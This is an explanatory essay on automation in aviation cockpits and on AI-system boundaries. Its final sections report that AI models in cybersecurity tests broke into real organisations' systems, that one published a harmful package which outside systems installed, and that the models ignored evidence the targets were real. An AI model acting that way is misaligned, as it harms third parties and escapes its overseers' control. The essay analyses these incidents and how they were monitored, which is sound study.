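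Modes are hardest to follow when the automation changes them itself. In an indirect mode change, the automation switches modes because of its own logic, the conditions it senses, or something the pilot did for another purpose. Because the pilot didn't command the change, they can't keep track of the mode by remembering their own commands.

Either event can lead to an automation surprise, which typically develops in this way:

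1. The crew's idea of what the automation is set to do no longer matches its actual setting.
2. The crew does not notice the difference on the displays.
3. The automation follows its actual setting.
4. The aircraft does something unexpected, such as flying through the altitude at which it should have levelled off.

The most important finding of the flight-deck studies is that crews generally discovered the mismatch from the aircraft's behaviour, not from the displays that were supposed to show what the automation was doing. By then they might have little time to recover. The risk was greatest when the automation acted without an immediately preceding instruction and gave weak feedback, and the crew had gaps in their understanding of it.

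Simulator sessions revealed a variety of such problems. The problems also occurred occasionally in ordinary flying, usually without serious consequences, and contributed to a few accidents. Woods and Sarter think that pilots' expertise hides much of the weakness in the design, because crews avoid troublesome functions and warn each other about them. That is plausible, but their summary gives no rates, so it shows that surprises recurred but not how common they were.

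Fewer modes would give pilots less to keep track of. Manufacturers add modes to satisfy different customers, and modes that do the same thing have different names on different aircraft. Airlines often taught a "basic" set and left pilots to learn the rest on the job, but airlines disagreed about which modes were basic.

### Asiana Airlines flight 214

On 6 July 2013, a Boeing 777 struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of its 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes how the crew lost automatic control of their speed:

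1. The aircraft was too high on its approach. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called "flight level change speed", which takes the aircraft to a selected altitude.
2. The selected altitude was above the aircraft, so it began to climb.
3. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. Moving the levers switched the autothrottle to a mode called HOLD, in which it does not control speed.
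5. The pilot lowered the nose, and the aircraft descended with its engines at idle.

The fourth step was an indirect mode change, because the pilot moved the levers to stop a climb and did not intend to give up speed control. The name "HOLD" may have added to the problem, since it could be read to mean that the autothrottle was holding the speed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change.

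At 500 feet, the speed was 137 knots, which was right for the approach, but it was falling quickly. The aircraft was also descending at about 1,200 feet a minute instead of the required 700 or so. At about 200 feet, only 15 seconds later at that rate, the crew realised that they were low and slow. They did not try to break off the landing until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer climb away in time.

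The crew could see the airspeed, the mode indication and the position of the thrust levers, and lights beside the runway showed that they were too low. But to recognise the danger, a pilot had to combine several readings and know what the HOLD mode meant. The NTSB attributed the crew's poor monitoring to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

The pilot flying the Asiana 777 that crashed told investigators he thought the autothrottle was "always working", according to Jacobsen in *Pilot in Asiana crash was 'very concerned' about routine landing*. The 777's autothrottle normally re-engages when the speed gets too low, but not when it is in HOLD mode. The captain's ground instructor had not understood this exception either, according to an Informa Markets article whose author took part in the NTSB's board meeting on the crash. Four years later, the author asked a 777 captain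 at a US airline about it and got the wrong answer.

The crew could easily have intervened by pushing the thrust levers forward. They also had a second way to intervene, which they probably did not know about. Each pilot had a flight director, which displays steering guidance. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) explains that if both flight directors had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have changed mode and kept the speed at 137 knots. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of switching both off and then one back on, but this crew followed it loosely and the two were never off together. Automatic speed control therefore depended on the order in which pilots worked the switches for a steering display.

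A better interface would have shown plainly that nothing was controlling the speed, and it could have warned the crew earlier. The aircraft's low-speed alert was designed to prevent stalls in cruise. Near the ground, a crew also needs enough height and time for idling engines to build up thrust. In its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), the NTSB asked the FAA to have specialists develop requirements for alerts that suit the phase of flight, and called for a special review of how the 777 controls its speed.

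Even so, the NTSB listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent first in its probable cause statement, and the complexity of the automation only as a contributing factor. A clearer mode display would not have corrected an approach that was too high from the start, but it might have given the crew time to abandon the approach.

### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals had probably blocked its airspeed probes. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) explains how the automation handled the loss of airspeed data.

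The A330's flight-control computers compare three airspeeds and normally use the middle one. If one differs too much from the others, the computers reject it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree too much, the computers reject them as well and change the control law. The control law is the rules that convert a pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under "normal law", the computers prevent a stall even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Under "alternate law", the pilot loses that protection and gets a stall warning instead.

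| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Autopilot disconnects, then the automatic thrust; the left speed display soon falls from about 275 knots to 60 |
| 02:10:16 | The pilot not flying says they have lost the speeds; the pilot flying is raising the nose |
| 02:10:36 | The left display is correct again, at 223 knots; the aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning starts to sound continuously; the pilot flying sets take-off thrust and keeps pulling the nose up |
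| 02:11:42 | The captain returns to the cockpit; within seconds the speeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying pushes the nose down; the speeds become valid and the warning sounds again |
| 02:14:28 | The recordings end as the aircraft hits the sea |

The stall warning sounded for 54 seconds, then stopped while the aircraft was still stalled, with an angle of attack above 40 degrees. The sensors that measure this angle need enough airflow to work, so the computers treat the readings as invalid when all three measured airspeeds are below 60 knots. This prevents false warnings but also suppresses real ones.

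The stall warning gave this crew misleading feedback. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airflow improved and the warning came back. A pilot who judged the action by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

The flight directors could also have misled the crew. Their guidance bars disappear when at least two of the three sources of air data are invalid, and reappear once two sources have agreed for about a second. The switches stay lit throughout. When the bars return, they follow the heading and vertical-speed modes, whatever the crew was using before. Air France told its pilots to switch off the flight directors when not following them, but this crew left them on.

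The pilots could see that the aircraft was climbing with its nose high and could hear the stall warning, but the A330 did not show them the angle of attack directly. The aircraft normally marks the speed at which the warning will sound, but the marker disappears when the flight-control computers reject the airspeed data.

The crew could still have lowered the nose by hand, and had the best chance of recovering if they did so early. The pilot not flying noticed the climb and repeatedly asked his colleague to descend. At 02:11:37 he took control, but the other pilot took it back almost immediately, and neither announced the change. In this respect, the problem was as much the coordination between the two pilots as their interaction with the machine.

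A better interface would have shown the crew that the autopilot had disconnected because the airspeeds were unreliable. It could have displayed the angle of attack and kept the guidance bars off until a pilot asked for them. The stall warning could have continued until there was positive evidence that the stall had ended. Flying reports that the BEA recommended reviewing how stall warnings work at very low airspeeds and improving the information instruments give the crew.

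### What an interface should show

Mumaw, who wants human-factors specialists to concentrate on interfaces, lists seven things an aircraft's automation should convey to its crew. The table applies his list to the two accidents.

| What to convey | Asiana 214 | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | The autothrottle is in HOLD | The autopilot is off and alternate law applies |
| Targets | 137 knots, but nothing is maintaining it | Which vertical speed the guidance bars are following |
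| Limits on reaching the targets | The autothrottle will not add thrust | The computers will no longer prevent a stall |
| Approach to an operating boundary | Soon too low and slow to climb away | The angle of attack is close to a stall |
| Validity of the data | No known problem | The airspeeds are unreliable, and later valid again |
| Whether the situation is reasonable | Idle thrust makes no sense with the speed falling near the ground | An airliner cannot lose over 200 knots in moments |
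| How to intervene | Push the thrust levers forward | Lower the nose |

The reasonableness check is the hardest to build. The other items mostly report what a computer already holds or could calculate, but this one requires designers to specify what makes sense in each phase of flight. For example, idle thrust is normal when the aircraft is high on an approach but dangerous at 300 feet with the speed falling. A badly chosen rule would produce false alarms.

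The list is also too long to display all at once. A crew that has just lost its autopilot first needs to know what to do, and only later which computer rejected which reading. Mumaw's list is therefore best used to check a design for gaps, not to decide what should appear first.

### Would a better interface be enough?

Skraaning and Jamieson regard Mumaw's focus on interfaces as too restrictive, and flight 447 partly supports them. A stall warning is about as direct as a message can be, yet the crew did not respond correctly in 54 seconds. Training alone was not enough either. All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months, but the BEA found that they did not connect the loss of speed readings with the procedure for it.

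Sometimes it is better to change what the automation does than how it appears. Feary and Roth (2014), in *Some Challenges in the Design of Human-Automation Interaction for Safety-Critical Systems*, argue that the difficulties "go beyond good interface development", particularly when users can't easily anticipate the automation's behaviour. At Schiphol, the same label could stand for two autothrottle behaviours, and a second label would have distinguished them. On the 777, designers could explain the HOLD exception more clearly, but if the autothrottle always corrected a dangerously low speed, pilots would have no exception to remember. That change would also give the autothrottle more authority, so designers would have to check that it could not add thrust when a pilot needed less.

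Interfaces also depend on working equipment. During the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in 2011, a tsunami cut off the electricity to several reactor units, and operators could no longer monitor or control important cooling functions. Feary and Roth describe how the operators used car batteries to power sensors and controllers. Rearranging the control-room displays would not have provided the sensor readings.

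Another common proposal is transparency, which means showing users how a machine reaches its decisions. Woods and Sarter point out that this does little for people who can't influence those decisions, because they may see exactly what is wrong and still be unable to correct it except by taking over. Transparency can also add to users' workload if designers respond to each accident with another indicator, since the extra data in the cockpit may make the important item harder to find.

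The two accidents show which information was missing or hard to use, but not how many crews a better display would save. To measure that, researchers could give each crew either the old or the new display, change a mode without telling them, and record how soon they notice and whether they then do the right thing. Unlike Boeing's tests for MCAS, these sessions should include the other alarms and tasks that would accompany the problem in flight.

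## Resilient supervision in aviation

A better display helps a crew with failures that its designers had in mind. Other failures surprise everyone, and the crew has to work out a response in flight. People often confuse three properties that help a system cope with trouble:

- Reliability is how rarely the system fails.
- Robustness is how well it keeps working through disturbances that its designers foresaw.
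- Resilience is its capacity to keep adapting when events go beyond what the designers planned for.

Heated airspeed probes that seldom ice up are reliable. Three probes and a computer that compares them are robust, because the aircraft can lose one and still measure its speed. A memorised procedure for flying without any airspeed reading also adds robustness, because it prepares the crew for a failure that somebody foresaw. Resilience matters when the procedure no longer fits the situation, as when the stall warning on Air France flight 447 stopped during the stall.

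A system that is robust to one disturbance may not be robust to another. In November 2008, an Airbus A320 crashed into the sea off Perpignan, France, after two of its three angle-of-attack sensors had frozen at similar values. Comparing three sensors protects against one bad reading, but if two agree on a wrong value, the system rejects the correct one.

### Graceful extensibility

In *The theory of graceful extensibility* (2018), David Woods set out the idea of "graceful extensibility", a system's ability to stretch when a surprise pushes it past its limits. Its opposite is brittleness, which Woods defines as a sudden collapse (quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Dealing with new kinds of trouble*, 2021).

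The theory assumes that resources are always finite and that change never stops. Surfing Complexity's *There is no escape from the adaptive universe* (2020) notes that these assumptions sound banal but that designers often ignore them. If both are true, every person, team and machine can cope with only so much, and sooner or later something will exceed that limit. Woods calls the room that remains "capacity for manoeuvre", and running out of it "saturation".

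Suppose an air traffic controller who can handle 15 aircraft has 10 when a storm diverts 8 more into the same airspace. The controller will be overloaded unless a supervisor splits the airspace and gives part of it to a colleague, who must already be trained and available. Woods (2019) argues more generally that responding to surprise requires investment beforehand. A manager who looks only at ordinary days may see the spare controller as a waste of money.

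Woods describes three ways adaptation can break down. A system can use up its capacity faster than it can add more, like an autopilot that silently corrects for ice until it reaches its limit. Its parts can work against each other, as the autothrottle and autopilot did near Schiphol. Or people can keep following a plan that suited earlier conditions.

### Hollnagel's four abilities in airline practice

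In the 2011 book *Resilience Engineering in Practice*, Erik Hollnagel argued that to be resilient, an organisation must be able to respond to what happens, monitor what could soon matter, anticipate what may come later and learn from what has already happened. Airlines have practices that support each ability.

A crew's ability to respond to problems starts with two pilots dividing the work. The pilot flying controls the aircraft's path, while the pilot monitoring handles the radio, reads checklists and checks the other pilot's actions. In an emergency, one can keep flying while the other looks for the cause.

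This arrangement works only if the pilots talk to each other. In 1978, a United Airlines crew ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while the captain was preoccupied with a landing-gear problem. His colleagues had failed to make him see how urgent the fuel shortage had become. Accidents like this led to crew resource management, training in which captains learn to ask for information and junior pilots learn to speak up.

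Pilots also need the skill to take over when the automation cannot fly the aircraft well. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train them in simulators to recover from full stalls and extreme attitudes, and to fly by hand without reliable airspeed readings. This addresses some of the skill loss that Bainbridge predicted. But if the instructor announces the exercise, pilots practise the manoeuvre without having to recognise when they need it.

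The pilot monitoring watches a single flight. Airlines also use flight-data monitoring across the whole fleet, with software that searches recordings of routine flights for events such as approaches flown too fast. The software can find close calls that nobody reported, but usually only of kinds that an analyst has defined in advance.

Anticipating is harder because it concerns events that may never have happened. Crews do it on a small scale when they discuss bad weather and possible diversion airports before departure. Airlines do it when they ask what could go wrong on a new route or with a new aircraft.

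In December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an approach clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly avoided a crash, but United had warned only its own pilots. In 1976 the United States opened a confidential reporting system, run by NASA so that pilots would not have to report their mistakes to the agency that could punish them.

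Independent investigation also supports learning. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. But investigation and reporting depend on what people disclose. The Lion Air crew that landed safely with the faulty sensor did not tell maintenance staff that they had used the cutout switches, so the next crew could not learn from their solution.

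### Can resilience be measured?

Critics argue that resilience is hard to test. An engine has a measurable failure rate, but a test of resilience needs an unforeseen event, and whoever writes the test has already foreseen it. The concept can also become circular. If analysts call a crew resilient because it recovered, its resilience cannot explain the recovery.

Hollnagel's own method is the Resilience Assessment Grid, a set of questions about each of the four abilities. Staff might rate, for example, how often their organisation reviews the list of events it is prepared for. The answers form a profile that managers can follow over time. However, the answers are opinions, and a good profile may only mean that staff think well of their preparations. Someone would still have to show that the ratings predict how the organisation copes with real surprises.

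A method that Cooke describes measures behaviour instead. Researchers staged a space mission in which people played mission control, astronauts and a lunar colonist, alongside a real robot standing in for a Mars rover. At set times they introduced disturbances such as an asteroid strike on the Moon. They continuously recorded who was talking to whom, where the vehicles were and how two participants' heart rates varied, then looked for significant changes in entropy, a measure of how varied a pattern is:

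H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

For radio traffic, pᵢ could be the share of messages on channel i. Four equally busy channels give an entropy of 2 bits. If one channel then carries 70% of the messages and the others 10% each, entropy falls to about 1.4 bits. The change suggests that people have reorganised how they work together. Comparing when it appears in each measurement can show how a disturbance spreads.

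But entropy cannot show whether the new arrangement was better, since a confused team would also change its pattern of conversation. Researchers would need to compare entropy with a measure of performance, such as how quickly the team restored the colony's oxygen supply.

A surprise is easier to plan than it sounds, because a test only has to surprise the participants. Researchers could give comparable crews the same unfamiliar failure, vary one resource, such as the number of pilots, and see which crews recover. This would show whether that resource helps, although it would not measure resilience to every possible event.

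### Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. As it climbed through about 7,000 feet, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines and fragments tore through the left wing. In its 2013 final report, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the failure to a badly made oil pipe. The pipe cracked, and the leaking oil caught fire inside the engine.

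Engine discs had burst before, and regulations already required designers to limit the damage from such failures. The A380's duplicated and separated systems kept it flying. But the fragments had damaged parts of the fuel, hydraulic, electrical, braking and flight-control systems, and no single checklist covered that combination.

The crew's most valuable resource was time. The aircraft was still controllable, so they held near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes working through the procedures on their display. They also had five pilots, more than usual, because two senior captains were on board for a check flight. Some could investigate while others flew.

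The pilots used evidence beyond the computer's messages. One went into the cabin to look at the wing. A pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the tail-camera view on a seat-back screen, which appeared to show fuel leaking. The crew decided against the fuel transfers prompted by the display because they did not trust the damaged fuel system. They deliberately departed from a procedure whose author could not have known the condition of this aircraft.

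The crew also needed to know whether they could stop on the runway. Their landing-performance program first gave no result. They removed the inputs for a wet runway, since the runway was dry, and the program then predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. Before landing, the captain tested the controls to make sure the aircraft would respond. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway.

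On the ground, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The crew kept the passengers on board while firefighters dealt with the danger, then had them leave by stairs, and nobody was hurt.

Luck also helped. Investigators found signs of a brief flash fire inside a wing fuel tank that had not spread. The flight shows how a crew can use spare time and people, but not whether two pilots would have managed without the other three. The ATSB issued a safety recommendation about the oil pipes within about a month of the accident, well before its final report, and airlines inspected other engines of the same type.

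### Certification after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, after the two MAX crashes, the US Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The act requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an airliner's flight path or airspeed without a pilot's command. It also directs the FAA to require safety assessments for significant design changes, and these must consider the effects on the whole aircraft and "realistic pilot response times".

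Another part of the law led to a 2024 rule requiring aircraft manufacturers to have safety management systems. These are formal processes for finding hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the measures work.

The FAA's separate 2024 rule on system safety assessments drew largely on older recommendations from an industry committee, so it was not purely a response to the MAX. It requires manufacturers to evaluate systems separately and in relation to each other. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and crews must receive the information they need to respond to unsafe conditions in time. The rule also sets stricter limits on hidden faults that could combine with a later failure.

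The accompanying guidance still lets manufacturers take credit for a crew's corrective action if the action does not require exceptional skill or strength or jeopardise other safety tasks. It describes numerical estimates of crew error as unfeasible. Manufacturers must therefore judge what an ordinary crew will do.

The FAA approved the redesigned MAX in November 2020. The redesign includes the limits on MCAS's authority that Boeing had announced earlier, and it disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if the two angle-of-attack sensors differ by more than 5.5 degrees. The FAA required a working alert for sensor disagreement and simulator training for pilots. Europe's regulator also allowed crews to silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker.

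| Change | Boundary the assessor must use |
|---|---|
| Safety assessments under the 2020 law | The human-machine system, because pilots' response times count |
| Manufacturers' safety management systems | The manufacturer's part of the sociotechnical system |
| 2024 rule on system safety assessments | The automated equipment and its interface with the crew |
| Guidance on pilot responses | The human-machine system, including the crew's other tasks |
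| Redesigned MCAS | The human-machine system, because its approval covered sensors, alerts and training |

None of these changes guarantees a realistic test. An assessor can include pilots in the analysis and still expect too much of them, as Boeing did. The requirement for realistic response times addresses this problem most directly, but to meet it properly, manufacturers must simulate the original fault and all its effects on the cockpit.

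### Single-pilot cruise

Airliners fly with at least two pilots, and long flights often carry more so that pilots can take turns resting. According to Travel Tomorrow, Airbus and Dassault applied to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) between 2019 and 2022 for approval to let one pilot rest during cruise while the other flew alone. Both would be in the cockpit for take-off and landing.

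Airbus said its new technology would let crews "better organise their presence in the cockpit". Reuters' *European regulator rules out single-pilot flying by 2030* reports that the industry also wanted to ease a labour shortage. The proposal would have barred pilots with medical conditions or too little experience from flying alone.

In June 2025, EASA concluded that, with current cockpit designs, solo cruise could not be sufficiently shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. A research consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre gathered the evidence from surveys, interviews, earlier studies and two simulator experiments.

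One concern was how anyone would notice that the lone pilot was ill or asleep. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) cites a 1971 simulation in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to detect subtle incapacitation. No available instrument could detect every form of it. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but after a sudden collapse the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times the delay in the simulation. Cargo flights may have no cabin crew.

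The second pilot would also take time to become useful, because sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure rapidly at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask.

Pilots may already take short naps during cruise, a practice called controlled rest. European guidance limits the nap to 45 minutes, with 20 minutes of recovery afterward. The proposed solo periods would last up to 150 minutes, during which the pilot flying could not leave the seat even to use the toilet.

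*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes the experiment that most closely tested supervision by one pilot. Nine crews flew two scenarios in an Airbus A350 simulator in September 2024. The captain left the cockpit, and the other pilot had to handle either a passenger's worsening illness or two hydraulic failures until the captain could help.

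The illness developed over four calls from the cabin. Four of the pilots summoned the captain after the first or second call, while five waited until the fourth, when a doctor asked for an immediate diversion. Most found the workload manageable. The hydraulic failures were harder, and three pilots rated the mental demand between 8 and 10 out of 10. One accidentally switched off the autopilot and noticed only because of a second warning.

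In 8 of the 18 runs, the pilot chose a diversion without waiting for the captain, and in 4 of those the choice changed after the captain returned to duty. One pilot had selected Lisbon without noticing that it was closed. But a captain in another crew made the same mistake after returning, so having a second pilot does not guarantee that somebody will catch an error.

Captains came back about two minutes after the call but were supposed to spend 15 minutes recovering from sleep before they acted. They broke this rule in five of the nine medical runs and six of the nine hydraulic runs. The researchers had sent them to a briefing room or a coffee bar rather than to sleep, so the experiment tested whether captains would keep to the rule, but not how well they would perform just after waking.

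The other experiment, in an A320 simulator, did examine sleep and fatigue. In 80% of crews, pilots reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. Yet crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted solo period as they did otherwise. The resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, so the experiment did not test the hardest case.

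These results are weak evidence that solo cruise is more dangerous. The A350 study had few crews and no comparison group with two pilots on duty throughout, and it was designed to identify hazards, not estimate their frequency. EASA's conclusion rests more on the burden of proof. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several proposed safety systems, so the researchers could not judge whether they would replace the second pilot's checks. That is a good reason to withhold approval, but it does not show that the systems could never work.

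Pilots in the A350 study also worried about how airlines would use the new arrangement. If regulators allowed longer flights because pilots could rest, waking the second pilot might make it impossible to reach the destination within legal working-time limits, so a pilot might hesitate to ask for help. In Woods's terms, the airline would have used its spare capacity for routine operations and left less for unexpected events.

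Pilots' unions welcomed EASA's conclusion. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, told the UN's aviation body that automation can make two pilots safer but cannot replace one of them without compromising safety. It doubted that the new risks could ever be reduced to a tolerable level. A statement in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* more cautiously called the result "not a final verdict". Neither the unions' confidence nor the manufacturers' can substitute for evidence, since both have an interest in the outcome, whether protecting jobs or selling aircraft.

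The manufacturers' plans have slowed. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* suggests that advanced projects such as Airbus's Dragonfly may stay at the research stage for some years. EASA does not expect to decide on new rules until the end of the decade, according to FlightGlobal's *EASA expects longer timeline to decision on reduced-crew operations in cockpit*.

EASA has left open the possibility of a "smart cockpit" that eases workload and monitors pilots' alertness. Manufacturers would first have to prove its benefits on flights with two pilots. That is a cautious way to test the equipment, but it can't show how well a lone pilot would recover when the equipment fails, because a second pilot would be there to help.

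## Where the boundary of a deployed AI system lies

As with cockpits, the AI system that a laboratory tests often differs from the one a company later deploys. A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that takes in text and produces more. It can delete a file or send an email only when other software carries out the commands it writes. Together, the model and that software can form an AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction between them.

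The four boundaries used for aircraft carry over to AI systems:

| Boundary | In an aircraft | In an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | The flight-control software | The model |
| Automated equipment | The software with its sensors and actuators | The model with its prompts, tools, permissions and runtime software |
| Human-machine system | The equipment, the cockpit displays and the crew | All of that with its interface and its user or overseer |
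| Sociotechnical system | The crew and aircraft with the airline, manufacturer and regulator | All of that with the developer, the deploying organisation and their suppliers |

A prompt is the text that gives the model its task and background. Permissions determine which files, accounts and networks the model can reach. The runtime software, often called a harness, passes text to the model, carries out its commands and controls how much of its earlier work the model can still use.

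Suppose an employee of an online shop tells an agent to remove duplicate customer records, and the agent deletes the live database instead of cleaning a test copy. The model wrote the wrong command, and the equipment had permission to delete live data. The employee gave a vague instruction and left the agent unsupervised. The shop had given the agent an administrator's password, and the developer had advertised it for unattended work. A spokesperson could call this an AI error or a user error, and either label would describe part of what happened.

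Prompts and permissions are easy to confuse. A shop that writes "do not delete anything" in the prompt relies on the model to comply, but if it removes the permission to delete, the model has no authority to delete anything, whatever it writes.

Whether a human is inside or outside the system also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a person whose input a process needs to produce a decision from one who can only stop or change a decision that would otherwise go ahead. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, this is the step from level 5 to level 6. The same person can have both roles. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its user to confirm each lane change but chooses its own route unless the user overrides it. The user is part of the lane-change process but outside the routing process, so a company that claims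 "a human in the loop" needs to specify which decision it means.

### One model, two scores

Testing a model requires software to give it the questions and collect the answers, so every test measures the model and that software together. The software can affect the result as much as the model does.

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of them. In September 2026 the organisation behind the benchmark tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, with two harnesses. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI designed.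 ARC Prize repeated the test at six settings for how much reasoning the model does:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

At maximum reasoning effort, switching from the Standard harness to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score by about 36 points and cut the cost from about $26,000 to $17,000. Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

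An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model's score rose when the company retained its reasoning and condensed its history. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got beyond the first. These are the company's own figures, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra make them easier to believe.

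Readers can draw false conclusions if they ignore the harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many news stories, including its own, compared Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is about 8 times Sol's score rather than nearly 13 times.

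ARC Prize says that the two harnesses serve different purposes. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Neither score is the model's "real" ability. A researcher comparing training methods needs the Standard score, while a customer deciding what to buy probably needs the Provider Adapter score.

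The difference matters for safety because developers test models for dangerous abilities before release. If they use a weak harness, they may approve a model that becomes much more capable once a customer gives it a better memory. The effect may be smaller in other tests, because ARC-AGI-3 requires long sequences of moves in which each discovery affects the next, which puts a model that loses its earlier reasoning at an unusual disadvantage. But agents also work through long sequences of steps, so a good score on single questions may be a poor guide to what they will do.

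### How Anthropic explained the same breaches three times

Within about six weeks, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its account of what had failed. The events took place in "capture the flag" exercises, in which a participant tries to break into a target computer and retrieve hidden information. Developers use these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability, and Anthropic ran them without the safeguards it adds to released models.

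Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) that three models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises. In the incident that later worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that 15 outside systems installed.

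A second account followed in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) on 31 August, and in September Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the models' behaviour. The three accounts placed the failure differently:

| Account | Counted as the failure | Placed outside it | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | The open connection, unclear limits and weak monitoring | Most of the models' conduct, which followed from a false belief | Better monitoring and stricter checks on suppliers |
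| 31 August | Operational security, together with biased reasoning and recklessness in the models | Anthropic's own internal security | Stronger isolation, monitors that stop a run, rules for partners and repairs to training |
| September | The misconfiguration, and misconduct that testing before release had missed | Ordinary use of released models, which have more safeguards | Tests based on the incidents, more training in when to stop, and an outside investigation |

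In July Anthropic called the events "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers and users intend. The company said that Mythos 5's conduct fell short of ideal, but argued that the models had, "arguably reasonably", mistaken real systems for simulated ones. By September it had concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real. It admitted that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed.

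The August remedies covered both the models and their environments. Anthropic told partners to isolate exercises from the internet by default, to check that each exercise has a solution, and to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts that might be wrong. It also paused part of its own training. Nolan (2026) reported a pause in training unreleased models, while Anthropic described a narrower pause of several weeks that covered higher-risk training tasks.

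Outside accounts were similarly divided. Fortune (2026) wrote that the models "broke out" of a test environment, which attributes the failure to their conduct, whereas Anthropic said they had used an open path. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an incident database entry whose summary is marked as AI-generated, combines the two explanations by recording a model malfunction that resulted from misconfigured environments.

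The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* blames the evaluation supply chain. All of Anthropic's incidents involved the same partner, and the publication had earlier connected one vendor with breaches at three laboratories. The article also mentions a Meta model that hacked a real company during a safety test. A shared vendor is good evidence of a shared weakness in the environment, unless that vendor ran most of the tests in which such a breach could happen.

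A letter from the office of US Representative Casar also includes Anthropic within the system boundary. It stresses that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone unnoticed for about three months, and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a breach of its own. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed, which strengthens this criticism.

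The counts from these searches do not give a useful failure rate. Anthropic's July review found 6 harmful runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. After the wider search, the total was 7 in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 1 in 69 million. The second figure is lower because the wider search covered a great deal of work in which a breach was never likely, not because the models became safer. BTW Media warns against treating even the first figure as a rate, because the runs differed in model, task and configuration. A useful rate would count only runs in which the connection was open and the model had some reason to look beyond its target, and nobody has published that number.

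### What "performed as designed" means for a learned system

Engineers could say that MCAS performed as designed because people had written down when it should act and how far it should move the stabiliser. Nobody wrote such rules for Mythos 5. Developers train a model by adjusting a vast number of internal values until its outputs score well on many examples. Those values determine what the model does in a new situation, but no one can look up the intended response and compare it with the actual one.

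Whether the models behaved as specified depends on what is taken as the specification. They pursued the task in their prompts, so in that sense they did what their operator had asked. They did not meet Anthropic's stated intention that Claude should behave appropriately even when other safeguards fail. Their conduct could also be compared with what training had rewarded. Anthropic searched its training records and found milder examples of biased reasoning, but no single root cause.

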